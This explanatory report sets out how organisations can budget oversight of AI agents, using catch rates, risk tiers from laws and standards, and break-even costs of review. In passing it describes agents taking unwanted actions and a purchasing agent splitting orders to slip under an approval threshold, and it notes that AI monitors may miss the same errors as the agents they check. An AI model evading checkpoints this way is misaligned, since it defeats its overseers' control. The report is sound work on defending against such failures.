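# How to Budget Oversight Across AI Tasks of Differing Stakes

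## What an oversight budget is and why it is limited

Companies and public bodies now give AI systems work that employees used to do, such as writing software, answering customers and updating records. Much of it goes to AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps and act on other systems, for example by editing files or sending messages. Agents make mistakes and sometimes take actions that nobody wanted. Oversight means finding these problems and stopping or repairing them.

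An organisation's oversight budget is the reviewer hours and computing power it is willing to spend on checking AI work, and the delay it is willing to accept. Delay counts because no one can use finished work while it waits in a queue, even if the approval itself takes a minute. Almost no oversight budget is large enough to check everything closely, so organisations have to choose which tasks get a close look and which go through unread.

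In this report, a review is a person's check of one AI output or action. An automated check is a rule, a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) or an AI model that inspects another AI system's output or action. For example, a rule might block every payment above a set sum, or an AI model might look for security flaws in a proposed code change. Escalation means passing a case from an automated check to a person or to a check that uses more resources.

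### Before, during and after an action

With approval, the agent proposes an action and waits until a person or an automated check allows it. Approval can prevent a loss entirely, but it usually takes more resources than any other form of oversight. Human reviewers spend time on every request, including harmless ones, while the agent sits idle. A request that takes one minute to read can delay a task overnight if it arrives after the reviewer has gone home. Human approval uses little computation. A false alarm blocks good work until somebody clears it, and long runs of harmless requests cause approval fatigue, in which reviewers become less attentive.

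Monitoring software reads the agent's steps as they occur and raises an alert or halts the run if it detects a problem. The expense is mostly computing power, since an AI monitor that reads everything the agent reads and writes may process about as much text as the agent does. People spend time only on alerts, though somebody has to be on call to answer them. Monitoring causes little delay unless a false alarm stops a run and leaves a half-finished job to sort out. Some of the harm may also be done before the alert arrives.

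In an audit, a reviewer examines finished work or the logs of what an agent did, usually for a sample of cases. Because the work has already gone out, audit adds no delay, and a false alarm takes up an investigator's time without interrupting anything. The organisation sets the sample size, so reviewer hours are easy to plan. Audit uses computing power to store the logs and to run an AI model if one does the first reading. It cannot prevent the errors it finds, but it can catch them while there is still time to reverse them. A random sample also gives an estimate of how often errors occur, which the organisation needs for setting its other checks.

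Outsiders can rarely see how well an AI developer oversees its systems. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measurements to change that. One tracks how well the company can oversee and intervene in its agents' actions.

### Stakes, catch rates and false alarms

The stakes of a task are the size of the loss if an error goes through, which depends on how far the error spreads and whether anyone can undo it. A wrong answer to one customer has lower stakes than the same wrong answer in a template that goes to a hundred thousand. Deleting a database does far less damage if there is a backup from that morning. Whether an error can be undone also affects when to check for it. An audit the next day is good enough for an error that staff can still reverse by then, but nearly useless for a payment that the bank cannot recall.

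Two rates describe how good a check is. The catch rate is the share of real errors or harmful actions that the check stops or reports; the rest are misses. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs or actions that it flags. When harm is rare, the false alarm rate applies to far more cases than the catch rate does.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a day, of which 10 are harmful, and a check is right 95% of the time on both kinds. Its catch rate is 95% and its false alarm rate 5%. Over many such days the average count looks like this:

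| | Harmful | Harmless | All actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.5 | 49.5 | 59 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 940.5 | 941 |
| All actions | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 9.5 of the 59 flags, or 16%, point to real harm. About five flags in six are false, because 5% of 990 is a good deal more than 95% of 10. In general, if *h* is the share of actions that are harmful, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are real is

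*hc* ÷ (*hc* + (1 − *h*)*f*).

If one action in a thousand were harmful, instead of one in a hundred, the same check would raise more than 50 false alarms for every real one. For half the flags to be real in the original example, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1%.

The check is still worth having. If a review takes six minutes, reading all 1,000 actions would take 100 hours, while reading the 59 flagged ones takes just under six. This is the reasoning behind staged checks, in which a quick check covers every action and a slower one covers only those the first flags. But the check misses one harmful action every two days on average, and whether that is tolerable depends on the stakes. The count also treats all harmful actions as equal, which makes the check look better than it is if the ones it misses tend to be the worst.

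A single accuracy figure doesn't show most of this, because a check that never flagged anything would be right about 99% of these actions and catch no harm.

### How fast the volume has grown

When people did the writing, a colleague could usually keep up with reading it, because writing took longer than reading. AI systems can now write faster than people can read. Citing the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, Montoro (2026) reported in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that the average daily amount of code per engineer in the three months to 30 September 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and engineers increasingly direct and review the work. At the 2024 reading speed, a reviewer who had spent an hour a day reading all of one engineer's code would now need more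 than 45 hours.

The figure is imprecise, however, because, as Montoro points out, the prospectus does not define a "contribution" or give the share of generated code that goes into use without human changes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave a multiple of eight for the second quarter of 2026, also relative to 2024, and acknowledged that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. The two figures may not count the same thing, so the jump from eight to 45 is a poor measure of growth over one summer. The overstatement does not reduce a reviewer's work, though, since a line that adds almost no value takes as long to read as any other.

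Oversight time also appears to be limited outside the codebase. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August interactive AI agents worked six times as many hours as employees. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many now build tools that show them what the agents are doing, which also uses some of the oversight budget. Anthropic is an unusually heavy user of its own product, and most employers probably use agents a good deal less. But according to Anthropic, the share of projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, that show coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

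In its amended prospectus, Anthropic lists as a business risk that its models may improve faster than it can measure and evaluate them, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). The data it uses to judge the pace of improvement arrive late, so it might notice a sharp acceleration only after it has happened.

### The measurability gap

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of having a machine do a task falls faster than the cost of having a person verify the result, so verification becomes the limit on how much value anyone gets from AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) One person can judge one agent's output well enough, but doesn't have enough hours to judge the output of a hundred agents working at once with the same care.

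Their model gives every task two costs. In its simplified form, the cost to automate is the difficulty of the task divided by the available computing power, a quantity that also takes in reusable knowledge. The cost to verify is

wage × feedback time ÷ experience.

Feedback time is how long it takes to find out how something turned out. It can be milliseconds for an error that a compiler reports and years for a venture capital investment. The formula counts the whole wait, not just the time spent reading, because whoever signs off remains liable until the error surfaces. Experience lowers the formula's total because an expert can often predict the outcome.

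If a reviewer with one unit of experience earns $100 an hour, verifying a task with a feedback time of two hours costs $200. If no one will pay more than $150 for the check, the task goes unchecked. A reviewer with twice the experience at the same wage could verify it for $100, so the check would go ahead. But if that reviewer earned three times the wage, verification would cost $300. Catalini and colleagues worry about this last case, in which an expert's wage rises faster than the expert's speed.

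The measurability gap is the share of tasks that are cheaper to automate than to give to a person, minus the share that people can affordably verify. This difference can understate the problem. Suppose agents can cheaply do 60% of tasks and people can affordably verify 50%, but only 30% of tasks are in both groups. The gap is 10 percentage points, but people cannot affordably verify half of the tasks agents can cheaply do, which make up 30% of all tasks. Catalini and colleagues call these tasks the "Runaway Risk Zone". Firms still have a reason to use agents for them, because firms keep the gains while others bear much of the loss from a bad error.

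The model's assumptions almost guarantee that the gap widens. Doubling the computing power doubles the share of tasks that agents can cheaply do, until they can do them all. It has no effect on verification, because the formula for verification does not include computing power. People's experience may even shrink, since they gain it by doing the routine work that agents take over.

All this is theory. Catalini and colleagues assume the curves rather than estimating them from records of real reviews, and they take the growth of computing power, the wage and the spending limit as given. They also count a check as execution, not verification, once a machine can perform it reliably, as with a software test that code either passes or fails. "Verification" therefore covers only what machines cannot yet do, so it is not surprising that it stays scarce.

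AI can also reduce the human time that checking takes, and Anthropic has some evidence of this. Claude now reads every proposed change to the company's code. In a retrospective analysis of bugs that had led to incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic found that this kind of review would have stopped about one in three. Very good engineers had missed those bugs, so catching a third is a real gain for little human time. But the review would still have missed about two thirds, and Anthropic did not publish a false alarm rate with the result.

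Catalini and colleagues accept part of the objection. They agree that tools that make an agent's behaviour easier to inspect shorten the feedback time and narrow the gap. But they doubt the use of AI models to check other AI models, because models that have learned from similar data may miss the same errors. The measured cost of checking then falls while the real risk grows. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* that Catalini describes the result as a false sense of confidence. The worry is plausible, but their model assumes a penalty for it rather than deriving its size. Anthropic's retrospective does not settle the matter either, because the company says engineers had written the code in question. The disagreement depends on whether automated checks improve as fast as the volume grows, and whether their misses are independent of the agents'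 mistakes.

Automated checks also use the computing part of the budget. Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* reports that the number of automated test jobs run on the company's code rose 25-fold in six months, and that engineers patched the test-selection service three times before finding a lasting fix.

Reviewer hours would remain scarce even with much better checks. At 45 times the volume, the agent in the earlier example would take 45,000 actions a day, and the same check would raise about 2,650 flags, which would take about 265 hours to review. Even without any false alarms, the real problems would take about 43 hours a day to review, compared with six hours for all the flags at the original volume. Review time would return to six hours only if the agent made far fewer harmful mistakes or people read only some of the flags.

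## Risk tiers in laws, standards and company policies

An organisation whose AI systems take thousands of actions a day cannot decide individually how closely to check each one, so it sorts the work into risk tiers, which are classes of tasks or systems that get the same kind and amount of oversight. Lawmakers, bank supervisors and standards bodies have also defined tiers, which many organisations must follow or choose to copy.

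Depending on the scheme, a risk tier may apply to a whole AI system, a use such as screening job applicants, a single action such as a payment, or the company that developed the model. This choice affects the oversight budget, because a tier for a whole system sets one level of checking for everything the system does.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act bans a few practices and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that needs outside certification, such as a lift, or because of its intended purpose. Annex III lists high-risk purposes in eight areas, including education, employment, policing and critical infrastructure. Examples include analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). The same language model can therefore be high-risk when it is used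 to rank job applicants but not when it is used to summarise meeting minutes.

The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, can claim an exemption for a listed system that poses no significant risk. For example, the system might only do a narrow procedural task such as sorting incoming documents. Systems that profile people never qualify. The provider itself decides whether a system qualifies, records that decision, and shows the record to the authorities if they ask.

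Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Another article requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

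The latest Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors, describes Article 14 of the EU AI Act as a set of functional requirements. The article specifies what an overseer must be able to do, but not how many outputs that person must read or how long to spend on each. It sets a number only for identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some leeway for police and border authorities.

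For most of the purposes in Annex III, the provider assesses its own compliance before selling the system, and national authorities can investigate afterwards.

None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, as Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European federation, reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the December 2027 date covers the Annex III list. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, describes the main changes as new deadlines and clearer powers for supervisors, with the risk-based approach intact. An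 employer that uses AI to rank applicants has about a year left to decide who will oversee the system and how.

### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for US federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21. According to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, the memorandum created a single class of "high-impact" AI to replace the separate classes for systems that affect rights and systems that affect safety. Agencies had 365 days to put the minimum practices for this class in place. The legal news site Mondaq puts the deadline in April 2026, so it has already passed.

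Under the memorandum, a use is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Agencies must presume that 15 listed categories are high-impact, including patient diagnosis, benefits eligibility and federal hiring. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency normally has to publish a summary.

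A use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so an agency cannot take it out of the high-impact class by adding a reviewer. If a reviewer's presence lowered the tier, the lower tier would then justify removing the reviewer.

High-impact uses require seven practices:

- testing before deployment
- an impact assessment
- continued monitoring
- training for operators
- human oversight
- a route to appeal, where appropriate
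- a way for users and the public to give feedback

Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review the impact assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. If a use does not comply, the agency must stop it safely. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt, and the chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate that power and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days.

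These rules specify paperwork much more precisely than review. Human oversight has to be "suitable for high-impact use cases", and the agency decides what that means. The memorandum recognises that human approval is sometimes the wrong control, and gives the example of an automatic safety mechanism that has to act at once to prevent harm.

### Bank models and bank agents

US banks used risk tiers long before AI agents. From 2011 they worked from SR 11-7, a supervisory letter on the statistical models banks use for tasks such as pricing loans. On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

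Under SR 26-2, how rigorously a bank oversees a model depends on the model's materiality, which has two parts, exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions, and the bank can often measure it, for instance by the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and models that manage financial risk or help meet regulations generally count as riskier. If a model is immaterial, the bank may only need to keep it on a list, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material.

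The guidance separately considers a model's inherent risk, which comes from its complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data. A simple, well-understood model can have low inherent risk and still need close oversight because a bank's whole mortgage portfolio depends on it.

The guidance also describes who should do the checking. "Effective challenge" means critical analysis by experts who know the subject, are independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the bank to get things changed. Standing matters because a reviewer who finds a fault but cannot delay a launch uses part of the oversight budget and may prevent no loss.

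SR 26-2 has little legal force. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. They expect it to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies describe as novel and rapidly evolving.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, addressed those systems in a framework for its examiners on 4 November 2026. The document uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, in line with a presidential order. It suggests that banks could tighten controls as the possible consequences of failure grow. A bank may classify a use by those consequences, by how much agency it gives the system, and by the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less, and the OCC gives the example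 of a simple rule-following agent that can start transactions, which may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

The degree of human oversight is an awkward item on that list. A payment agent is safer with a diligent reviewer than without one, but the added safety comes from the reviewer, not the agent. M-25-21 avoids this problem. A bank that counts oversight when setting the tier should at least record what the tier would be if nobody were checking.

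Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the framework's two main forms of oversight: approval by a human "in the loop", and monitoring by a human "on the loop" who has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Banks may choose between them according to consequences, autonomy, reversibility and operating volume. Volume matters because approval that works for 20 payments a day may be impractical for 20,000. The firm stresses that the framework creates no new requirements or supervisory expectations for banks.

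State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that these agencies' umbrella group has published its own questions, documents and risk tiers, which examiners may use. A bank may therefore face different risk tiers depending on who inspects it.

### Voluntary frameworks and company policies

The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has no fixed risk tiers. NIST published version 1.0 in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for any organisation. The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "map", an organisation identifies where and how it uses AI, decides how much risk it will tolerate, and documents its process for human oversight. Under "govern", it sets procedures that match the amount of risk management to that tolerance. It then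 measures the risks and ranks them for treatment by impact, likelihood and available resources.

Unlike most tiering schemes, NIST's framework allows for the possibility that an organisation won't have enough resources to give every high-tier case the attention it needs. But it gives no method for dividing the resources there are. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the framework to be revised to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, which have little to do with how an organisation ranks its risks.

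Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, also voluntary, covers oversight of individual actions. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, published it in January 2026. It calls on organisations to define checkpoints at which an agent needs human approval. According to a summary by Bengio and colleagues, the four possible triggers for a checkpoint are high stakes, an irreversible action, unusual behaviour and a boundary set by the user.

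Suppose an agent handles a company's purchasing. It can compare prices without approval. Signing a three-year contract or permanently deleting a supplier's records would need approval because of the stakes. An order for 40 times the usual amount of paper would count as unusual behaviour, even if it cost little. The manager might also want to approve anything over $1,000. The same agent therefore gets very different amounts of oversight depending on the action, which a single label for the whole system could not provide.

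The Singapore Consensus takes a similar approach in a companion report on agents from July 2026. Its human oversight principle calls for people to make decisions at defined points, based on the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Bengio and colleagues say agents now take too many steps for people to approve each one, so besides approval they list active monitoring, review in batches and oversight with the help of AI. They leave the combination to the deployer, and would let an agent with a reliable record work with fewer approvals. If one agent hands work to others, whoever runs the coordinating software should keep oversight consistent along the chain. The principle is not legally binding, but the companion report draws on input from leading developers of models and agents.

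Several companies had already built similar tiers into their products. Bengio and colleagues describe three levels in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. Operator asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a yes or no, or hand control back so that a person can change the details of an action. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, lets a person approve, edit or reject each use of a tool under a policy the developer configures. Anthropic's Claude Code also has tiers for actions.

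Unlike the laws, these company policies use software to halt the agent at the checkpoint. They are also easier to weaken, since a developer can often remove a checkpoint by changing a setting. Frequent checkpoints can also cause approval fatigue. Microsoft, in its response to a US government consultation, argued for sending reviewers only the higher-impact or uncertain actions.

### The frameworks compared

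| Framework | What gets a tier | What decides the tier | Oversight | Who checks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A system | Intended purpose, or a role in product safety | People who can understand, override and stop the system | Usually the provider, with national authorities able to investigate | Law; high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| OMB M-25-21 | A use | Effect on rights or safety; 15 presumed categories | Seven minimum practices, including "suitable" human oversight | An independent reviewer in the agency; the chief AI officer | Deadline passed in April 2026 |
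| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | No fixed tiers | The organisation's own risk tolerance | A documented process | The organisation | Voluntary |
| Federal Reserve, SR 26-2 | A model | Exposure and purpose | Rigour in proportion to materiality | Experts independent enough to be objective | Replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026; not enforceable; excludes generative AI and agents |
| OCC examiner framework | A use | Consequences, transfer of agency, human oversight | Approval or active monitoring, as the bank judges best | The bank, then OCC examiners | Issued in November 2026; sets no requirements |
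| Singapore's agentic AI framework | An action | Stakes, reversibility, unusual behaviour, user's limits | Human approval at checkpoints | The deploying organisation | Voluntary |
| Singapore Consensus | An action | Risk, reversibility, sensitivity | A mix of approval, monitoring, batch review and AI assistance | The deployer | Expert guidance from July 2026 |

The frameworks with the most legal force classify AI systems or their uses. Only voluntary frameworks classify actions, which is unfortunate for anyone planning an oversight budget, because reviewers spend their time on actions.

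A separate group of US state laws puts developers, rather than tasks, into tiers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds annual independent audits from 2028. Because a developer has the same duties whether its model writes birthday poems or runs a payroll, these laws don't help a customer decide how to check its own work, though they may make the underlying models safer.

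### Tiers with a target failure rate

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems for chemical plants have long had a more exact kind of tier. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems that dates from the late 1990s, has four safety integrity levels. Each comes with a limit on how often the protection may fail. For a system that has to act no more than about once a year, the limits concern the chance that it fails when needed:

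| Safety integrity level | Chance of failure when needed | Equivalent catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 90% to 99% |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 99% to 99.9% |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% to 99.99% |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% to 99.999% |

For systems that work more often or continuously, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead. The catch rates in the last column translate the standard into AI oversight terms and are not part of it.

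To find the level, engineers estimate how often the dangerous event would occur without protection and decide how often they could tolerate it. The highest acceptable chance of failure is

tolerable rate ÷ unprotected rate.

Suppose pressure in a tank would reach a dangerous level once every ten years, and a rupture is acceptable at most once every 2,000 years. The shutdown system can then fail at most once in every 200 times it is needed, or 0.5%, which requires level 2. If the plant stood next to a school and a rupture were acceptable only once every 20,000 years, the limit would be 0.05%, which requires level 3. The stakes set the acceptable rate of ruptures, which determines the tier and therefore how reliable the protection must be.

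The same division works for an AI agent. The agent in the earlier example took 10 harmful actions a day, or 300 in a 30-day month. If its owner can tolerate one uncaught harmful action a month, the check may miss at most 1 in 300, so it needs a catch rate of about 99.7%. The check in the example caught 95%, so it would miss 15 a month, which is 15 times the owner's limit.

None of the AI frameworks in the comparison gives its tiers such a target. The closest provision in the EU Act requires providers to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions, but that figure describes the AI system, not the person or software checking it.

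Copying the engineers calls for caution, partly because proving a low failure rate takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that a check misses fewer than 1 in 300 harmful actions, a tester would need to run about 900 independent harmful cases through it without a miss. For 1 in 10,000, the number is about 30,000. Test results may also go out of date faster for an AI system than for a valve, because the system may change with an update or meet an attacker who has studied the check. For software, IEC 61508 itself prescribes stricter development methods at higher levels instead of relying on failure statistics, because a software fault appears every time the right conditions arise rather than at random, as wear does.

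Even a rough numerical target would be useful, however. An organisation that aims for 99% and measures between 80% and 90% learns that it needs a better check or a less dangerous agent. If it had aimed only for "appropriate" oversight, the same measurement wouldn't show whether it had fallen short.

The standard also sets how independent the system's safety assessor must be at each level. At level 1, the assessor can be an independent colleague from the same department. At level 4, the assessor must belong to a separate organisation.

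### One label, many actions

Assigning one risk tier to a whole system can waste much of the oversight budget. Suppose a high-risk recruitment system takes 1,000 actions a week, of which 950 are interview reminders and 50 are rejections, and the company has 25 reviewer hours. If reviewers divide their time equally among all the actions, each gets a minute and a half. If they review only the rejections, each gets half an hour. The EU Act doesn't forbid the second arrangement, since it only requires oversight to be proportionate, but the high-risk label doesn't indicate that this arrangement would be better.

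A manager can easily make the opposite and more dangerous error of reading "not high-risk" as "needs little checking." An agent that can pay suppliers or delete a customer database may not appear in Annex III, because the Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights rather than a company's own money.

Tiers for actions avoid both problems, but they can miss a series of small actions that add up to a large one. If the purchasing agent needs approval only for orders above $1,000, it can place twelve orders of $900 with one supplier and commit $10,800 without review. It may do this simply because it split the job into convenient pieces, not to evade the limit. A limit on the daily total would catch this, and Singapore's trigger for unusual behaviour might too. The Federal Reserve similarly says that banks should assess models together as well as individually, because several may depend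 on the same data or assumptions. Ten agents built on one language model may likewise make the same mistake on the same day.

### Who picks the tier

The people who know a system best usually assign its risk tier, and they also gain from a lower one. Suppose a sales team's agent sends 600 quotations a month. In the higher tier, a reviewer spends ten minutes on each, which takes 100 hours and costs $6,000 at $60 an hour. In the lower tier, a reviewer reads one in twenty, which costs $300. The team saves $5,700 a month and its quotations go out faster. If the extra errors cost $20,000 a month, mostly to customers and the complaints department, the lower tier still looks like a success to the team, even though the organisation and its customers together are $14,300 a month worse off.

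This can happen without dishonesty, because words such as "significant" and "principal basis" leave room for judgement, and a team under pressure to launch will tend to interpret them in its own favour. The same problem can arise with the EU exemption, since the provider decides whether its own system poses a significant risk.

M-25-21 has the better safeguards. It presumes that the listed categories are high-impact, so an agency has to justify a lower classification in writing and usually in public. SR 26-2 warns of misaligned incentives between the people who develop a model and those who validate it, but leaves the remedy to the bank. Either arrangement can fail if the chief AI officer or risk committee also wants the launch to go ahead. An organisation could also have a separate office reclassify a random sample of low-tier uses every few months to see how often teams had chosen too low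 a tier.

A compliance department that makes the whole decision has the opposite incentive, to put nearly everything in the top tier, because it would be blamed for an accident but wouldn't pay for the reviewers or lose business to delays. Reviewers then have so little time for each task that a top-tier rating adds little scrutiny. It is better if whoever sets the tier answers for both the losses from accidents and the cost of checking.

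### How much oversight is enough

Almost every text in the comparison requires or recommends oversight in proportion to risk, but almost none specifies how much. For example, two employers might use AI to screen job applicants. At one, a reviewer confirms 400 decisions in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds. At the other, a reviewer with the same training confirms 40, or one every 12 minutes. Both reviewers can override or stop the system, and both know about automation bias. Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical threshold that would distinguish the two employers, though a court or regulator might well find the first employer's oversight ineffective.

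The legal texts can be defended as setting a minimum. M-25-21 calls its rules minimum practices and an initial baseline, and encourages agencies to develop their own. A law also has to be simple enough to enforce, because regulators have limited resources for oversight too. An inspector can establish from a contract and a few interviews that a company uses AI to rank applicants. Checking whether the company put each of a million actions in the right tier would require the logs, a good knowledge of the business and a great deal of time.

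Fixed numbers could also do harm. A rule requiring five minutes of review for every decision would waste time on interview reminders and might allow too little for a disputed loan. A required catch rate would tempt companies to test their reviewers on easy errors. Numbers written into a statute are slow to change, while AI systems change every few months. The EU leaves much of this detail to technical standards, and delays in writing those standards were part of the European Commission's case for postponing the high-risk rules.

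This is a good defence of the law, but it doesn't justify an organisation treating compliance as proof that it checks enough, because a minimum set for every employer in Europe can't be the right amount for each of them. The objection about enforcement is also much weaker inside a company, which already has its own logs and can change its numbers at any time.

A company can therefore treat the legal class as a minimum and add finer tiers. It would sort actions by how much harm they could do if nobody checked them, and someone outside the team would confirm the sorting. Each tier would get a target for the share of harmful actions that oversight may miss, and a date for measuring that share. For the purchasing agent, the company might accept missing one in ten harmful orders that it can cancel the next day, but only one in a thousand harmful contracts that it can't.

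## Working out what one review is worth

A company that sets its own targets for missed errors also has to know when a review is worth the reviewer's time. It can compare the average loss a review prevents with the cost of the review. This takes only a few numbers, and rough estimates are often enough.

### The break-even rule

Suppose an AI agent approves refunds, 2% of them are wrong, and a wrong refund costs the company $200. Without review, the average loss per refund is 2% of $200, or $4.

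A reviewer who caught every wrong refund would save the whole $4. If the reviewer catches 70% of them and approves the other 30%, each missed error still costs $200, on top of the price of the review. The average loss falls from $4 to $1.20, so the review is worth $2.80. If *h* is the error rate, *c* the catch rate and *L* the loss per error, review lowers the average loss from *hL* to *h*(1 − *c*)*L*, a saving of *hcL*.

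The company pays for this saving with the reviewer's time, the delay while work waits, and the cost of false alarms. A review therefore pays when

error rate × catch rate × avoidable loss > reviewer time + delay + false alarms,

with everything on the right converted into money. Only the avoidable part of the loss counts, because an error still costs something to correct when a reviewer catches it. If a wrong refund costs $215 when it goes through and $15 of staff time when a reviewer stops it, the avoidable loss is $200.

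Factories have long used a simpler version. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* describes the all-or-none rule of quality control specialist W. Edwards Deming. Under this rule, a factory inspects every incoming part if the share of defective parts is greater than the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing a product that contains a bad one. Otherwise it inspects none. If inspection costs $1 and repair costs $50, the threshold is 2%. The rule leaves out the catch rate, the share of bad parts that inspection finds. This omission matters little when a gauge measures a bolt, but if an inspector missed half the bad parts, the threshold would rise to 4%.

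*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the rule for software that reads documents such as invoices and bank statements, allowing for a reviewer who makes mistakes. Under this rule, no single confidence threshold suits every field on a page, because a wrong account number costs far more than a misspelt street. A review that costs more than the error would isn't worth doing, even when the output is certain to be wrong.

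Reviewers can also do harm by overruling correct outputs. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. They counted a reviewer's errors as heavily as the model's. Handing cases to a reviewer then improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on those cases. The model was right on about 93% of them, so a reviewer who was right 90% of the time made the results worse, while one who was right 95% of the time improved them.

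### Four streams of work at one company

Suppose a company uses AI to summarise customer calls, decide refunds, write code changes, and run infrastructure commands, which alter the servers and databases the company depends on. Reviewers cost $80 an hour. For now, assume that reviews cause no delay and no false alarms.

| Stream | Tasks a month | Error rate | Avoidable loss per error | Catch rate | Value of one review | Review time | Cost of one review |
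|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 10,000 | 5% | $5 | 60% | $0.15 | 5 minutes | $6.67 |
| Refunds | 2,000 | 2% | $200 | 70% | $2.80 | 5 minutes | $6.67 |
| Code changes | 300 | 3% | $20,000 | 50% | $300 | 45 minutes | $60 |
| Infrastructure commands | 50 | 0.5% | $1,000,000 | 60% | $3,000 | 30 minutes | $40 |

Reviews of code changes and infrastructure commands are worth more than they cost, but reviews of summaries and refunds are not. The agent makes the fewest mistakes with infrastructure commands, yet reviewing one is worth 20,000 times as much as reviewing a summary. A manager who assigned reviewers to the task with the highest error rate would have them read summaries and would lose about $6.50 on each review.

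The rule does not depend on the number of tasks. That number matters when the company divides its hours among the streams, which is a separate problem.

Delay can change these answers. The code review is worth $240 more than it costs. If a waiting change costs the company $15 an hour and sits overnight for 16 hours, the delay cancels that gain. If the review is done within an hour, the delay costs at most $15 and the review is still well worth doing.

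Work waits longer when reviewers are busier. In the queueing model in *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026), the average wait is proportional to *ρ* ÷ (1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is the share of reviewers' time already taken. Raising *ρ* from 80% to 90% increases this factor from 4 to 9, which more than doubles the wait. Each extra review also delays everything behind it in the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo conclude that a rational reviewer with a long queue will let more drafts through unread. A company that sees this may need to reduce the incoming work, because telling reviewers to be more careful would lengthen the queue.

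The average cost of false alarms per review is the share of good outputs, times the false alarm rate, times the cost of one false alarm. Suppose 97% of code changes are good, reviewers wrongly reject 10% of those, and each rejection wastes two hours of an engineer's time at $80 an hour. False alarms then cost 97% × 10% × $160, or about $15.50 per review, which still leaves the code review worth more than it costs.

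### Estimating the loss

The company's own incidents are usually the best starting point. For wrong refunds, it can check its accounts for how much it paid out and how much it recovered. For a bad code change, it can add up the engineers' hours, the sales lost during the outage and any compensation. It also has to decide whether to count losses to customers and other outsiders.

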